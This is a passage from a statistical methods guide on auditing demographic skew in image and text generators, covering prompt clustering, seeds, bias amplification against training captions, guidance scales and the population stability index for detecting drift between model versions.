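The method needs enough prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. It notes that tests at the 5% level raise false alarms 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 groups. The invented audit has only ten prompts, so the auditor should at least replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26, the value for ten observations. Group A's 95% interval then runs from about 54% to 80%.

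Comparisons between models are an exception if both models receive the same prompts. A prompt that produces many women from both models has little effect on the difference between them. The auditor can calculate the difference for each prompt and average the results, which makes the comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the design effect here would correct in the wrong direction. To compare models, it shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

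When an auditor compares two sets of prompts, for instance in two languages, they should estimate ρ within each set. Otherwise a real difference between the sets is counted as random variation between prompts. In one such comparison in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 3.83 when estimated within each language and 5.35 from both together.

### Four ways to ask for a person

Balestri's audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, published in February 2026, shows that wording can strongly affect the output. Each model generated 400 images for each of only four prompts, for a total of 3,200. Each prompt was one of the phrases below followed by the word "photorealistic". People might use the four phrases interchangeably, like the near-synonyms that Teo and colleagues tried with Stable Diffusion.

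| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

GPT's figure of 29.4% women has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points for these exact prompts, but it is almost useless as an estimate for neutral prompts in general. The correlation within prompts is about 0.45, which gives a design effect of roughly 180, so the 1,600 images are only as informative as about nine independent ones. This raises the standard error to 16 points, and a 95% interval based on four prompts runs from below zero to about 81%. Without the "someone" prompt, the share of women would have halved to 15%.

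The Gemini result is more robust. Women are a large majority for every phrase, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 83% to 100%. The difference between the models is also fairly robust. Gemini produced more women for all four phrases, by 27 to 86 points, and a test that treats the four differences as the observations gives a p-value of about 0.02. Balestri's chi-square test treated all 3,200 images as separate observations, which is appropriate for a claim about these four phrases but overstates the evidence for a broader claim. Because Balestri chose the phrases rather than drawing them at random, even the wider intervals are only a rough guide.

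Sensitivity to wording can differ between traits. Overall, more than 95% of the people in each model's outputs were white, and Balestri reports that the racial pattern was stable across the four phrases. An auditor therefore needs a separate ρ for each trait, and ideally for each group.

### Random seeds

*Diffusion* models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A *random seed* is a number that determines the noise, so the same prompt and seed normally give the same image. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in such images.

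Auditors often reuse a small set of seeds for every prompt, which makes results easier to reproduce but can make outputs for different prompts resemble one another. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) combined ten prompts with ten seeds and found that the generator's internal representations were more alike for images that shared a seed than for images that shared a prompt. When *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion for four objects of a given kind, one seed gave a correct image in 14 of 16 cases and another in only 3. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) also reports that some starting noise suits a prompt much better than other noise. These studies show that seeds can create dependence between outputs, but because they examined layout and accuracy, they do not show how much seeds affect demographic composition.

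If the invented audit used the same 20 seeds for all ten prompts, and profiles that shared a seed had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would rise by 9 × 0.05, from 2.9 to 3.35, and the effective sample size would fall from 69 to about 60. Using new seeds for each prompt avoids this loss. Balestri left the seeds unfixed, as an ordinary user would.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence more directly related to demographics. It has 1,831 scenes, each with three prompts. One leaves an attribute open, another specifies the stereotypical attribute, and the last specifies its opposite. For example, a neutral prompt asks for a person sprinting on a track, and the other two specify a Black or a White runner. Many attributes are demographic, but others are traits such as wealth or intelligence.

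The image model Qwen-Image generated images from each prompt with three seeds. A vision-language model scored every image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. The "lean" of a neutral image is how much closer its score is to the stereotypical image's score than to the opposite image's. The neutral, stereotypical and opposite images in each comparison share a seed, which is useful because some of the random variation cancels.

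Leans from two single seeds correlated at 0.62, so one image is an unreliable guide to how a prompt behaves. The mean of three seeds has a *reliability* of 0.83, which is the correlation to expect between it and the mean of three new seeds. The calculation uses the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of seeds and r is the correlation between two of them. Ten seeds would raise the reliability to 0.94.

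The denominator is the design effect. When the correlation is high, a few images are enough to characterise one prompt, but further images of the same prompt add little to an average over many prompts. With a correlation of 0.62, three images per prompt contribute as much to that average as 1.3 independent images.

### Choosing prompts by their results

Dai and colleagues selected 1,831 scenes from 4,705 candidates, keeping those whose neutral images leaned toward the stereotype according to at least one of two AI judges. Some scenes will have passed by chance, because of the seeds used. To check, the researchers regenerated a random 300 of the selected scenes with three new seeds. The mean lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20. Of the 259 scenes that the main judge had originally rated as leaning toward the stereotype, 66% did so again.

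On new seeds, 61.2% of the selected scenes leaned toward the stereotype, compared with only 8.7% of a sample of rejected scenes. The selected scenes therefore had a real tendency, but the first set of images overstated it. The same overstatement occurs when an auditor runs many prompts and reports the most skewed ones. Generating new outputs for those prompts gives a fairer estimate of their drift.

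Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of neutral images and its opposite in 5%. These rates may not hold for other prompts because, as Dai and colleagues warn, the prompts were not a random sample.

A simple template cannot replace such a sample. For 246 subjects that could be drawn alone, Dai and colleagues compared a prompt describing a detailed scene with the prompt "a photo of" the same subject, this time using Stable Diffusion 3. The average squared difference between the two leans was about twice what would be expected if the type of prompt made no difference. An audit of "a photo of a nurse" may therefore be a poor guide to how a model depicts nurses in the detailed scenes that users request.

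### Several people in one output

A single response can contain several people, as in a list of five customers or an image of two colleagues. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) asked image generators for pictures of two people with different occupations and classified the gender of each. Counting both people in 100 such images gives 200 labels, but the two labels from each image are not independent.

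If the two people always belonged to the same group, the 200 labels would carry as much information as 100 independent ones. The correlation can also be negative. A model that always drew one man and one woman would produce exactly 50% women in every batch, with a ρ of −1 and a design effect of zero. We couldn't infer from that 50% what the model does when a prompt asks for one person, because it might then always draw a man.

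The response is usually the right unit of analysis. The auditor can calculate the share of women in each response and use the variation between responses to estimate the standard error. Balestri labelled only the largest face in each image, which avoids the dependence between faces in the same image but limits the result to the most prominent person.

### Whole runs as the unit

Sometimes all the outputs in a batch are dependent on one another. If a provider changes its software between Monday and Tuesday, for example, all of Monday's outputs may share a feature that Tuesday's lack. Researchers can allow for this without identifying the cause by repeating the whole procedure several times and treating each run as one observation.

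*The Personality Trap*, the study of people generated from personality tests, used this design. In each run, the researchers gave a model the same 826 completed questionnaires and asked it to generate one person from each. They did ten runs with the original answers, five with the answers changed to maximise neuroticism, and five with the answers changed to maximise psychoticism, a trait associated in the questionnaire with aggression and antisocial behaviour. They reported the mean and standard deviation across runs and compared the conditions with t-tests.

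With the original answers, the share of women among the people GPT-4o generated averaged 25.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs, close to the 1.5 or so expected from independent draws. For GPT-3.5, the average was 90.8% and the standard deviation was 2.1 points, about twice the 1.0 expected from independent draws. Each GPT-3.5 run of 826 people therefore estimated the share of women only about as precisely as 180 independent draws would. A change in the provider's software between runs could cause this extra variation, as could other influences shared within a run.

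The choice between treating people or runs as independent matters for small effects. When the answers maximised psychoticism, GPT-3.5's share of women fell from 90.8% to 88.7%. Treating all 12,390 people as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0003, while using the published means and standard deviations for the 15 runs gives about 0.02. The paper marks the result as below 0.01. The choice makes no practical difference to the largest effects. In the same comparison, the share of non-binary people from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 3.2% to 96.7%, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point in each condition.

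All ten runs used the same prompt template and the same 826 questionnaires, whose answers GPT-4o had produced. They can show whether a result is reproducible with those inputs, but not whether it applies more widely. A model could give nearly identical results in every run and very different ones with another template.

An auditor can cover both kinds of variation with a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples the data in stages. The Korean panel study resampled households, then people within them, then one of each person's answers. For EXAONE, this gave an interval 1.17 points wide for the average error, compared with 1.18 when the researchers ignored the variation between repeated answers. That variation hardly mattered because most of the averages covered 200 to 600 people, but it would matter much more in an audit with ten prompts.

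### The distance of the average and the average of the distances

After measuring the outputs of many prompts, the auditor has to combine the results. The auditor can pool all the outputs and measure how far their composition is from the reference, or measure each prompt's distance from the reference and average the distances.

Suppose a model receives one prompt for an engineer and one for a nurse, 100 times each, and the reference distribution is half women and half men. If every engineer is a man and every nurse is a woman, the pooled outputs are 50% women and their total variation distance (TVD) from the reference is zero. Measured separately, the outputs for each prompt have a TVD of 0.5, the largest possible against this reference, so the average of the two distances is 0.5.

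With the same reference and equal weights, the pooled distance is never larger than the average distance, because pooling lets opposite errors cancel. The two are equal when no group is overrepresented for one prompt and underrepresented for another. In Balestri's results, measured against equal shares, the Gemini images have a TVD of 0.437 either way, because women were overrepresented for every phrase. The GPT images have a pooled TVD of 0.206 and an average TVD of 0.319, because "someone" produced mostly women and the other phrases produced mostly men.

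If each prompt has its own reference, such as the workforce of the occupation it names, the auditor should compare the pooled outputs with the average of those references, weighted the same way as the prompts.

The pooled result also depends on the mix of prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 61.0% of 965 images and took this as evidence of a systemic bias toward men. The share was 93.0% for stereotypically male professions, 22.5% for stereotypically female ones and 68.3% for the rest. If the prompts had included only stereotyped professions, with two female ones for every male one, the pooled share of men would have been 46%, and the models would have seemed to favour women slightly. Pooling also hides larger skews within the three categories, which are about 30 points from an equal split on average, compared with 11 points for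 the pooled share.

Pooling and averaging can even give opposite directions for the same change. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four image models to generate 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, while others added a setting and activity that were either related to the job or unrelated to it. They measured how concentrated the labels for each visual attribute were, from 0 if all labels were equally common to 1 if only one appeared. The attributes included gender, age and skin tone, as well as clothing, objects and camera angle.

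| Concentration | Occupation only | Unrelated setting |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations pooled | 0.452 | 0.499 |
| Average of separate occupations | 0.724 | 0.694 |

The attributes of people show the same pattern on their own. Kolli and colleagues explain that unrelated settings pulled different occupations toward a shared default. The occupations became more alike, which raised the pooled figure, while the images within each occupation became slightly more varied. The average contradicts what a reader might conclude from the pooled result alone, that unrelated settings strengthen the stereotype of each occupation.

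Kolli and colleagues averaged over equal numbers of images per occupation, because small samples make a model's outputs look more concentrated than they are. For the pooled increase, they obtained an interval of 0.030 to 0.050 by resampling occupations instead of individual images, so the interval accounts for how the result might vary with the choice of occupations.

### Prompts with uniform outputs

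A simpler summary is the share of prompts for which every output falls into the same group. Google used it alongside the pooled composition in its 2024 report on Imagen 3. The report explains that a biased model could score well on the pooled figures if the set had as many stereotypically feminine prompts as masculine ones, because the opposite stereotypes would cancel out.

Imagen 3's outputs were slightly further from an even age split overall than Imagen 2's, but more varied for individual prompts. The share of people who appeared to be under 30 rose from 55.6% to 58.2%, while the proportion of prompts that produced only one of the two age categories fell from 36% to 26%.

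The share of uniform prompts depends heavily on the number of outputs. A prompt that produces men 95% of the time would give only men in about 60% of batches of 10, 36% of batches of 20 and fewer than 1% of batches of 100. Results are therefore comparable only if every prompt has the same number of outputs and the same categories. The measure also treats a nearly uniform batch the same as a balanced one. A model that drew one woman in every 100 engineers would seldom produce a uniform batch of 500, although its outputs would barely differ in composition from those of a model that drew no women.

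| Summary | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the pooled composition | Do all the outputs together match the reference, for this mix of prompts? | Opposite errors cancel |
| Average of the prompts' distances | How far is a typical prompt from its reference? | Sampling noise raises every distance |
| Share of prompts with uniform outputs | How often would someone who repeats a prompt see only one group? | Depends on the number of outputs per prompt |

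The pooled distance suits questions about a service's whole output, provided the auditor weights the prompts by how often people use them. The average distance is closer to what someone sees when they use one prompt repeatedly. In the invented audit, with a ρ of 0.1, individual prompts could be about 20 points from the census on average even if the composition over all possible prompts matched it exactly.

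Twenty profiles for each of ten prompts are too few to measure the average distance well. If no prompt produced drift, sampling noise would still give an average distance of about 14 points, compared with 4.5 points for 200 profiles per prompt. An auditor who wants both summaries therefore needs many prompts and many profiles for each.

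## Comparing outputs with the training data

*Bias amplification* occurs when a model's outputs exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. To measure it, the reference distribution p is taken from the training data instead of a population, and the result can differ from a comparison with the population. Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in only 20% of the training images of that occupation, and a generator also draws women 20% of the time. Women's share of the outputs is 20 percentage points below their share of the workforce, but the model has not amplified the imbalance because the outputs match the training data.

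Some researchers also use "amplification" to describe how far outputs are from a population. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generated images with the US workforce in 365 occupations, and called a bias "amplified" if the majority gender's share was higher in the images. It was higher in almost all male-majority occupations. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn that a comparison with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model has amplified the bias in its training data or only reproduced it.

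The usual measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied models that label images. About 66% of the people cooking in the training images were women, but the model labelled 84% of cooks as women, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 points.

Generators that take no prompt are easier to audit because an auditor can compare all the outputs with all the training images, as Zhang and colleagues did for faces and clothing. For a generator that takes prompts, the auditor must decide which training images correspond to each prompt.

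### Stable Diffusion and its captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much depends on that decision. They studied two early image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images came from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each occupation they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

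where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. Each term is the distance from an even split, so the result is positive if the generated images are further from even than the training images are. For mechanics, with 17.6% women in training and 1.6% in the images from one prompt, it is 48.4 − 32.4, or 16.0 points.

Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of 62 occupations and four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". From the training data, they first took a random 500 images for each occupation whose captions named it. They labelled both sets with the same classifier and kept only images with a single face and a confident label. People who checked 200 of the images agreed with 98% of the labels.

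The first comparison gave an average amplification of 12.57 points for version 1.4. The researchers then changed which training captions they used, and finally changed the prompts.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those that don't indicate gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
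| Most similar, and no indication of gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The first four rows use the same generated images, so the fall from 12.57 to 4.35 comes entirely from the choice of training images. The figure for version 1.5 fell similarly, from 12.07 to 3.59.

### Why the captions matter

More than half of the captions (59.5%) indicated gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Captions did this more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among the mechanics, 68% of the women had such a caption, compared with 30% of the men.

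If those rates apply to the mechanics, 17.6% of whom were women, removing the images with gendered captions leaves about 6 women and 58 men from every 100 images. The share of women falls to about 9%, and the amplification for the same prompt falls from 16.0 to about 7 points. The model was trained on many pictures of female mechanics, but most of their captions used the words "female mechanic", so the prompt "mechanic" more closely resembles the captions of the men.

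Captions also differ from prompts in meaning. Many LAION captions with the word "president" refer to the head of a company or a club, while the model usually depicted a head of state. Choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduces this mismatch, although a caption worded like a prompt may still accompany a different kind of picture.

The same may be true of skin tone. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that people describing images tend to mention skin tone when it is darker and omit it when it is lighter. A comparison based on all captions would then exaggerate the amplification of lighter skin.

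The same thing could happen with text. Suppose the auditor in the invented audit could search the language model's training data and identify residents' ethnic groups even where the texts don't state them. The auditor finds that 60% of the residents described belong to group A, as in the census, so the model's 67% would look like an amplification of 7 points. But if the texts state the ethnic group of 20% of the people in group A and 50% of everyone else, group A makes up about 71% of the people whose group is not stated. Compared with the texts about those people, which are closer to the audit's prompts, the model slightly underproduces group A.

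### Short prompts are what people use

One objection is that people write short prompts rather than LAION captions. Someone who asks for a mechanic still gets a man about 98% of the time, however the training captions are worded. Seshadri and colleagues accept that few people would use training captions as prompts and do not recommend doing so.

With short prompts, the outputs are 12.57 points more skewed than the training images of the same occupations. This is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what users see. When the model receives the same text that accompanied the training images, the difference is 0.68 points. This figure matters to a developer looking for the cause, because it measures how much the model adds to the imbalance when the prompts match the training text.

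The 0.68-point amplification is low partly because many captions specify gender. When a caption indicated gender, the generated person's gender matched the training image 98.4% of the time. For captions that did not indicate gender, the average amplification was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures were significantly above zero, so a little amplification remained even when the prompts were identical to the training captions.

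Matching the captions does not fully explain the results for the short prompts either. With the strictest matching, the average was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues suspect that other differences between captions and prompts, which they did not identify, account for some of the remainder.

The remedy depends on the cause. If gendered captions are responsible, a developer could rewrite them to resemble the prompts people use, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. In principle, a model whose training pictures of mechanics were all captioned "mechanic", with no mention of gender, would draw more women when prompted with that word alone. Seshadri and colleagues did not train a new model to test this.

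### When the training data are nearly balanced

Sampling noise in T makes measured amplification too low when T is close to 50. With two groups, |T − 50| is the total variation distance from an even split, so noise makes it positive on average even when the true share is 50%. In that case, measured amplification is about 1.8 points too low with 500 training images and 2.8 points too low with 200, roughly the number left after removing the gendered captions. Noise in G makes measured amplification too high when G is near 50. These biases probably explain little of the fall in the averages, because only two of the 62 occupations, painter and graphic designer, had a training share within two standard errors of 50 in the original sample.

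A larger problem is that sampling noise can change which gender is the majority. Seshadri and colleagues excluded an occupation if women were the majority in the training images and men in the generated images, or the reverse, because such a change did not fit their definition of amplification. They therefore excluded graphic designers, who were 52.8% women in the training sample and 11.8% women in the images from the first prompt. If the true training share is 52.8%, about one sample in ten would have less than 50% women by chance. With 49% women in the sample, graphic designers would have been included in the average with an amplification of 37 points, the largest of any occupation.

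Fourteen of the 62 occupations changed direction for that prompt and version 1.4. Seshadri and colleagues published the share of women for every occupation, so readers can recalculate the average with other rules.

| Treatment of the 14 occupations | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Excluded, as published | 10.24 |
| Included, using the same formula | 10.80 |
| Included, counting a shift away from the training majority as negative | 1.05 |

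The last rule follows the original definition by Zhao and colleagues, which measures the change in the share of whichever group was the majority in training. Under that rule, the large reversals almost cancel the amplification in other occupations. Even so, the model did not reproduce its training data. The share of women changed by an average of 16.4 points per occupation, ignoring direction, and sampling noise would account for only about 2.5 points of that.

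The exclusion also leaves out the largest change. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training images and 82.5% of those generated with the first prompt. With the second prompt the figure was 15.6%, so the average included surgeons again, as a case of amplification. The averages for different prompts therefore cover different sets of occupations, and the averages for different sets of captions can too.

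It would be clearer to report how many occupations moved toward the training majority, away from it, or past an even split (here 41, 7 and 14). An auditor should also report the signed change in each occupation. Where a single occupation matters, the auditor should use a two-sample test, because T is also an estimate. With more than two groups, the total variation distance between the group shares in the generated and training images doesn't require choosing a majority.

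An exactly balanced training set has no majority to amplify. When T is 50, the formula gives zero or a positive number, whichever gender the model favours. *DPA* (2024) proposes a new measure for models that classify data. It reports that no earlier measure could both distinguish positive from negative amplification in a balanced dataset and separate the two directions of amplification, group to task and task to group.

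### Fifty per cent is not always the right dividing line

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, identify another weakness in the measure. In COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men, so the measure treated ovens as associated with men. But men were about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were associated with women. When a model exaggerated that association by predicting fewer men with ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

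A model that predicts one group too often overall can also appear to amplify stereotypes. The same model predicted a man in 75.6% of images, although men appeared in 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cut-off so that the overall share was correct, the measured amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. An auditor of a generator should check whether one gender's share has risen across all prompts before concluding that the model exaggerates the stereotype of each occupation.

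They also recommend computing confidence intervals from several trained models, because models trained with different random seeds can have almost the same accuracy but differ noticeably in fairness. Auditors can't measure this variation by generating more images from one model, and few can afford to train a large image generator several times.

### The same model with different settings

Amplification depends on how the user generates the images, even when the trained model and the prompt are fixed. Many diffusion models use *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them by an amount set by the *guidance scale*, w. In the convention used here, a scale of 1 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged, and higher values make the image follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety.

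Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe an idealised version in which guidance multiplies the probability of each image by the probability of the prompt given that image, raised to the power w. If the second probability depended only on the person's gender, the ratio of women to men would be

ratio at scale w = ratio in all images × (ratio for the occupation ÷ ratio in all images)^w

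Suppose women are 45% of the people in all images and 20% of those in images of one occupation. The formula gives 20% women at a guidance scale of 1, 7% at 2 and 2% at 3. For an occupation with 48% women, it gives 54% at a scale of 3, because women's share in that occupation is higher than their share in all images. Guidance could therefore reverse an imbalance as well as amplify it. The formula describes real generators only loosely, and it cannot explain a change as large as the one for surgeons.

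Roos and colleagues trained small diffusion models on data with a built-in association, such as faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men, and then varied only the generation settings. At low guidance scales with few steps, the association was weaker in the outputs than in the training data, but at high guidance scales it was stronger.

The number of steps also affected the share of men in the outputs. When Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", that share generally rose with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%. Each figure comes from at least 673 images, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The share of men was still rising after a score for image quality had stopped improving. They did not call this amplification because the difference between captions and prompts left them without a reliable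 figure for the share of men among lawyers in the training data.

Some samplers add fresh random noise while the image is forming. In models trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, adding more noise strengthened the link between digit and colour, but only during a middle part of the process. Roos and colleagues hypothesise that noise at that stage tends to move an image from a rare combination to a common one, and that the errors from using few sampling steps help the model reach rare combinations.

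Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the effect of guidance from the rest:

total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

Guidance bias is the difference between the model's outputs with and without guidance, and model bias is the difference between its outputs without guidance and the target. The training share can serve as the target. In a hypothetical case, women make up 40% of the matched training images, 38% of the outputs without guidance and 25% of the outputs at the usual guidance scale. Guidance then accounts for 13 of the 15 percentage points of shortfall, so retraining the model to remove the other 2 would help little.

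Kim and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been trained to produce balanced outputs at one guidance scale also drifted from balance at others. The method they proposed, which alters the prediction made without the prompt, kept demographic shares more stable.

An audit should record the guidance scale, the sampler and the number of steps, and use the settings users are likely to have. Rahman and colleagues go further and judge a model by its largest gap from the reference across a list of guidance scales fixed in advance, reusing the same random seeds at every scale. A claim about all the scales needs more images than a claim about one. With five scales and 500 images at each, their 95% margin is about 7 points either side of the largest gap.

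### What later work found about the training data

Seshadri and colleagues worked with samples of captions, while Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled almost 200 million people pictured in that dataset. They then generated images for thousands of social categories with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit on the share of women in a category's training images explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women among the generated people.

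The 64% figure does not separate bias caused by the data from bias added by the model. If a model doubled every category's distance from an even split, a straight line would still predict its outputs perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues also compared short prompts with all captions containing the category's name, so the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found could affect this comparison too. Girrbach and colleagues' results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who were not white.

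Generated images can also become training data for later models, which could amplify bias in a loop. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, gradually replaced the photographs in two training collections with images from Stable Diffusion. The models trained on the mixtures did not become uniformly more biased, and on some tasks their bias fell. But those models matched images with text or wrote captions, so the experiment does not show whether bias would grow in an image generator trained the same way.

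Developers still cannot reliably determine what training data will give a model's outputs the demographic composition they want. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an open problem. Its example is an image generator whose share of women in each profession should match US labour statistics. Giving the training data the same shares is not enough, and the paper reports that no current training method produces the match.

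## Detecting change between versions and over time

Companies sometimes update a model without notice and withdraw the earlier version, so an auditor has to save outputs in advance to detect a change. The reference distribution p is then the demographic composition of the earlier version's outputs, and q is that of the later version's. The auditor can only estimate p and q from samples.

The design keeps everything fixed except the system itself. The auditor sends both versions the same prompts, the same number of times and with the same settings, and stores the full texts or images so that others can recheck the labels. The auditor then shuffles the two batches together and gives them to one labeller, which has no information about which version produced each output and stays the same throughout. A downloaded classifier stays the same, but a language model that runs on a company's servers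 may not, because the company can update it at any time. Human labellers' standards can also shift over several months, so they should label both batches in the same period.

If the earlier version is still available, a second batch from it is a useful control. Two batches from the same version should differ only by sampling noise, so a larger difference means something else in the procedure is varying.

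### Changes outside the model

The table shows three ways in which the invented audit could report a change although the model is the same.

| What changed | Result before | Result after | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new labeller still recognises 98% of group A's profiles, but wrongly assigns only 4% of other profiles to the group, down from 10% | 67% in group A | 64.9% in group A | Label the stored profiles again |
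| The service now adds "from group B", or another smaller group, to 10% of prompts | 67% in group A | 60.3% in group A | Send the prompts directly to the model |
| A new census puts group A at 57% of the population, down from 60% | 7 points above the census | 10 points above the census | Compare the two batches with each other |

Banks check whether their current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender looks up everyone's record for marketing, each person gains an enquiry and the model reclassifies some of them as high risk, although nobody's finances have changed. They point out that measures of population change cannot distinguish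 this from a real shift in who the customers are. Similarly, when demographic labels shift, these measures cannot distinguish a change of labeller from a change in the outputs, so the auditor has to design the comparison to rule out the former.

Prompt rewriting is different because it changes the people shown in the outputs users receive, even though the company has not retrained the model. An auditor who cannot send prompts directly to the model cannot distinguish rewriting from retraining, and so can claim only that the service has changed.

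A revised census affects each version's distance from the population, but not the difference between the two versions' outputs. As with the Korean persona dataset, official figures can change while the outputs stay the same, so an auditor who reports drift from a census over time should measure both versions against the same edition of that census.

### The population stability index

The usual measure of change in banking is the population stability index, which the section on distance measures mentioned briefly:

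index = Σ (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

A group adds nothing to the index if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. A value below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model.

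Suppose, as in the section on significance tests, that the earlier version of the invented model produced 120, 38, 26, 12 and 4 profiles from groups A to E. The index for the later version's 200 profiles is 0.027, which would usually be taken to mean that nothing important has changed.

The thresholds ignore the number of outputs. When q and p are close, ln(q ÷ p) is approximately (q − p) ÷ p, so the index is approximately

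Σ (q − p)² ÷ p

which is the chi-square distance. If both versions have the same true share s for a group, the difference between their observed shares has a variance of s(1 − s) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two batches. Dividing by s gives the group's average contribution, (1 − s) × (1/n + 1/m). With k groups, the values of 1 − s add up to k − 1, so the average index when nothing has changed is about

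(k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With five groups and 100 profiles from each version, sampling noise alone raises the index to about 0.08 (4 × 0.02), most of the way to the first threshold.

The same approximation gives the index's whole distribution when nothing has changed. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* that, for two samples of sizes n and m sorted into k categories, the index multiplied by nm ÷ (n + m) then roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 profiles from each version, the multiplier is 50, so an index of 0.1 gives a chi-square value of 5. With five categories, unchanged versions would exceed that value about 29% of the time.

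| Profiles from each version | Chance of exceeding 0.1 with no change | Chance of exceeding 0.25 with no change | Threshold that gives 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 18% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 29% | 1.4% | 0.19 |
| 200 | 4% | Below 0.01% | 0.095 |
| 2,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.0095 |

With large samples, the thresholds can instead miss real changes. If each version produced 2,000 profiles in the same proportions as before, the index would still be 0.027, well below 0.1, even though group A had gained 7 points and the p-value of about 0.00002 was strong evidence that the versions differ. If women and men each started at 50%, women's share could fall to 35% before the index reached 0.1, and to about 26% before it reached 0.25.

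One defence of fixed thresholds is that they apply to the size of a change, not the strength of the evidence for it. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 customers in which the male share rises from 50% to 50.5%. A significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few people would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. The index for that shift is only 0.0001. On this view 0.1 is a tolerance, but nobody has explained why a 15-point fall in women's share should count as no change.

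This also affects how to read a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, which used five equally common groups and a real shift with a true index of 0.1. When they compared each sample with fixed reference shares, the index exceeded 0.25 in 25% of samples of 50 but in only 0.01% of samples of 500. They treat both results as failures, but only the first is. The samples of 500 correctly show that the true index is below 0.25.

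An auditor also has to use the right multiplier, which is n if the reference is a set of exactly known shares. Treating the earlier version's 200 profiles as exact would raise the multiplier from 100 to 200 and lower the p-value in the invented audit from about 0.60 to 0.24. Nie and colleagues did the reverse at eBay, where they used the index to check that software was dividing visitors evenly among 100 buckets. They compared visitors with an exact even split but applied the two-sample formula, which doubles the threshold when the two samples are the same size. That probably explains much of the index's performance in their simulation, where it raised no false alarms in 500 cases without a fault, compared with 53 for the ordinary chi-square test.

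### When a group is rare

The 29% figure applies when every group is reasonably common. In the invented country, group E has a 2% share, so a batch of 100 profiles has no one from it about 13% of the time. In 23% of comparisons between two unchanged versions, exactly one of the batches has no group E profiles, which makes the index infinite. Adding the comparisons in which the index is finite but above 0.1 brings the false-alarm rate to roughly 40%.

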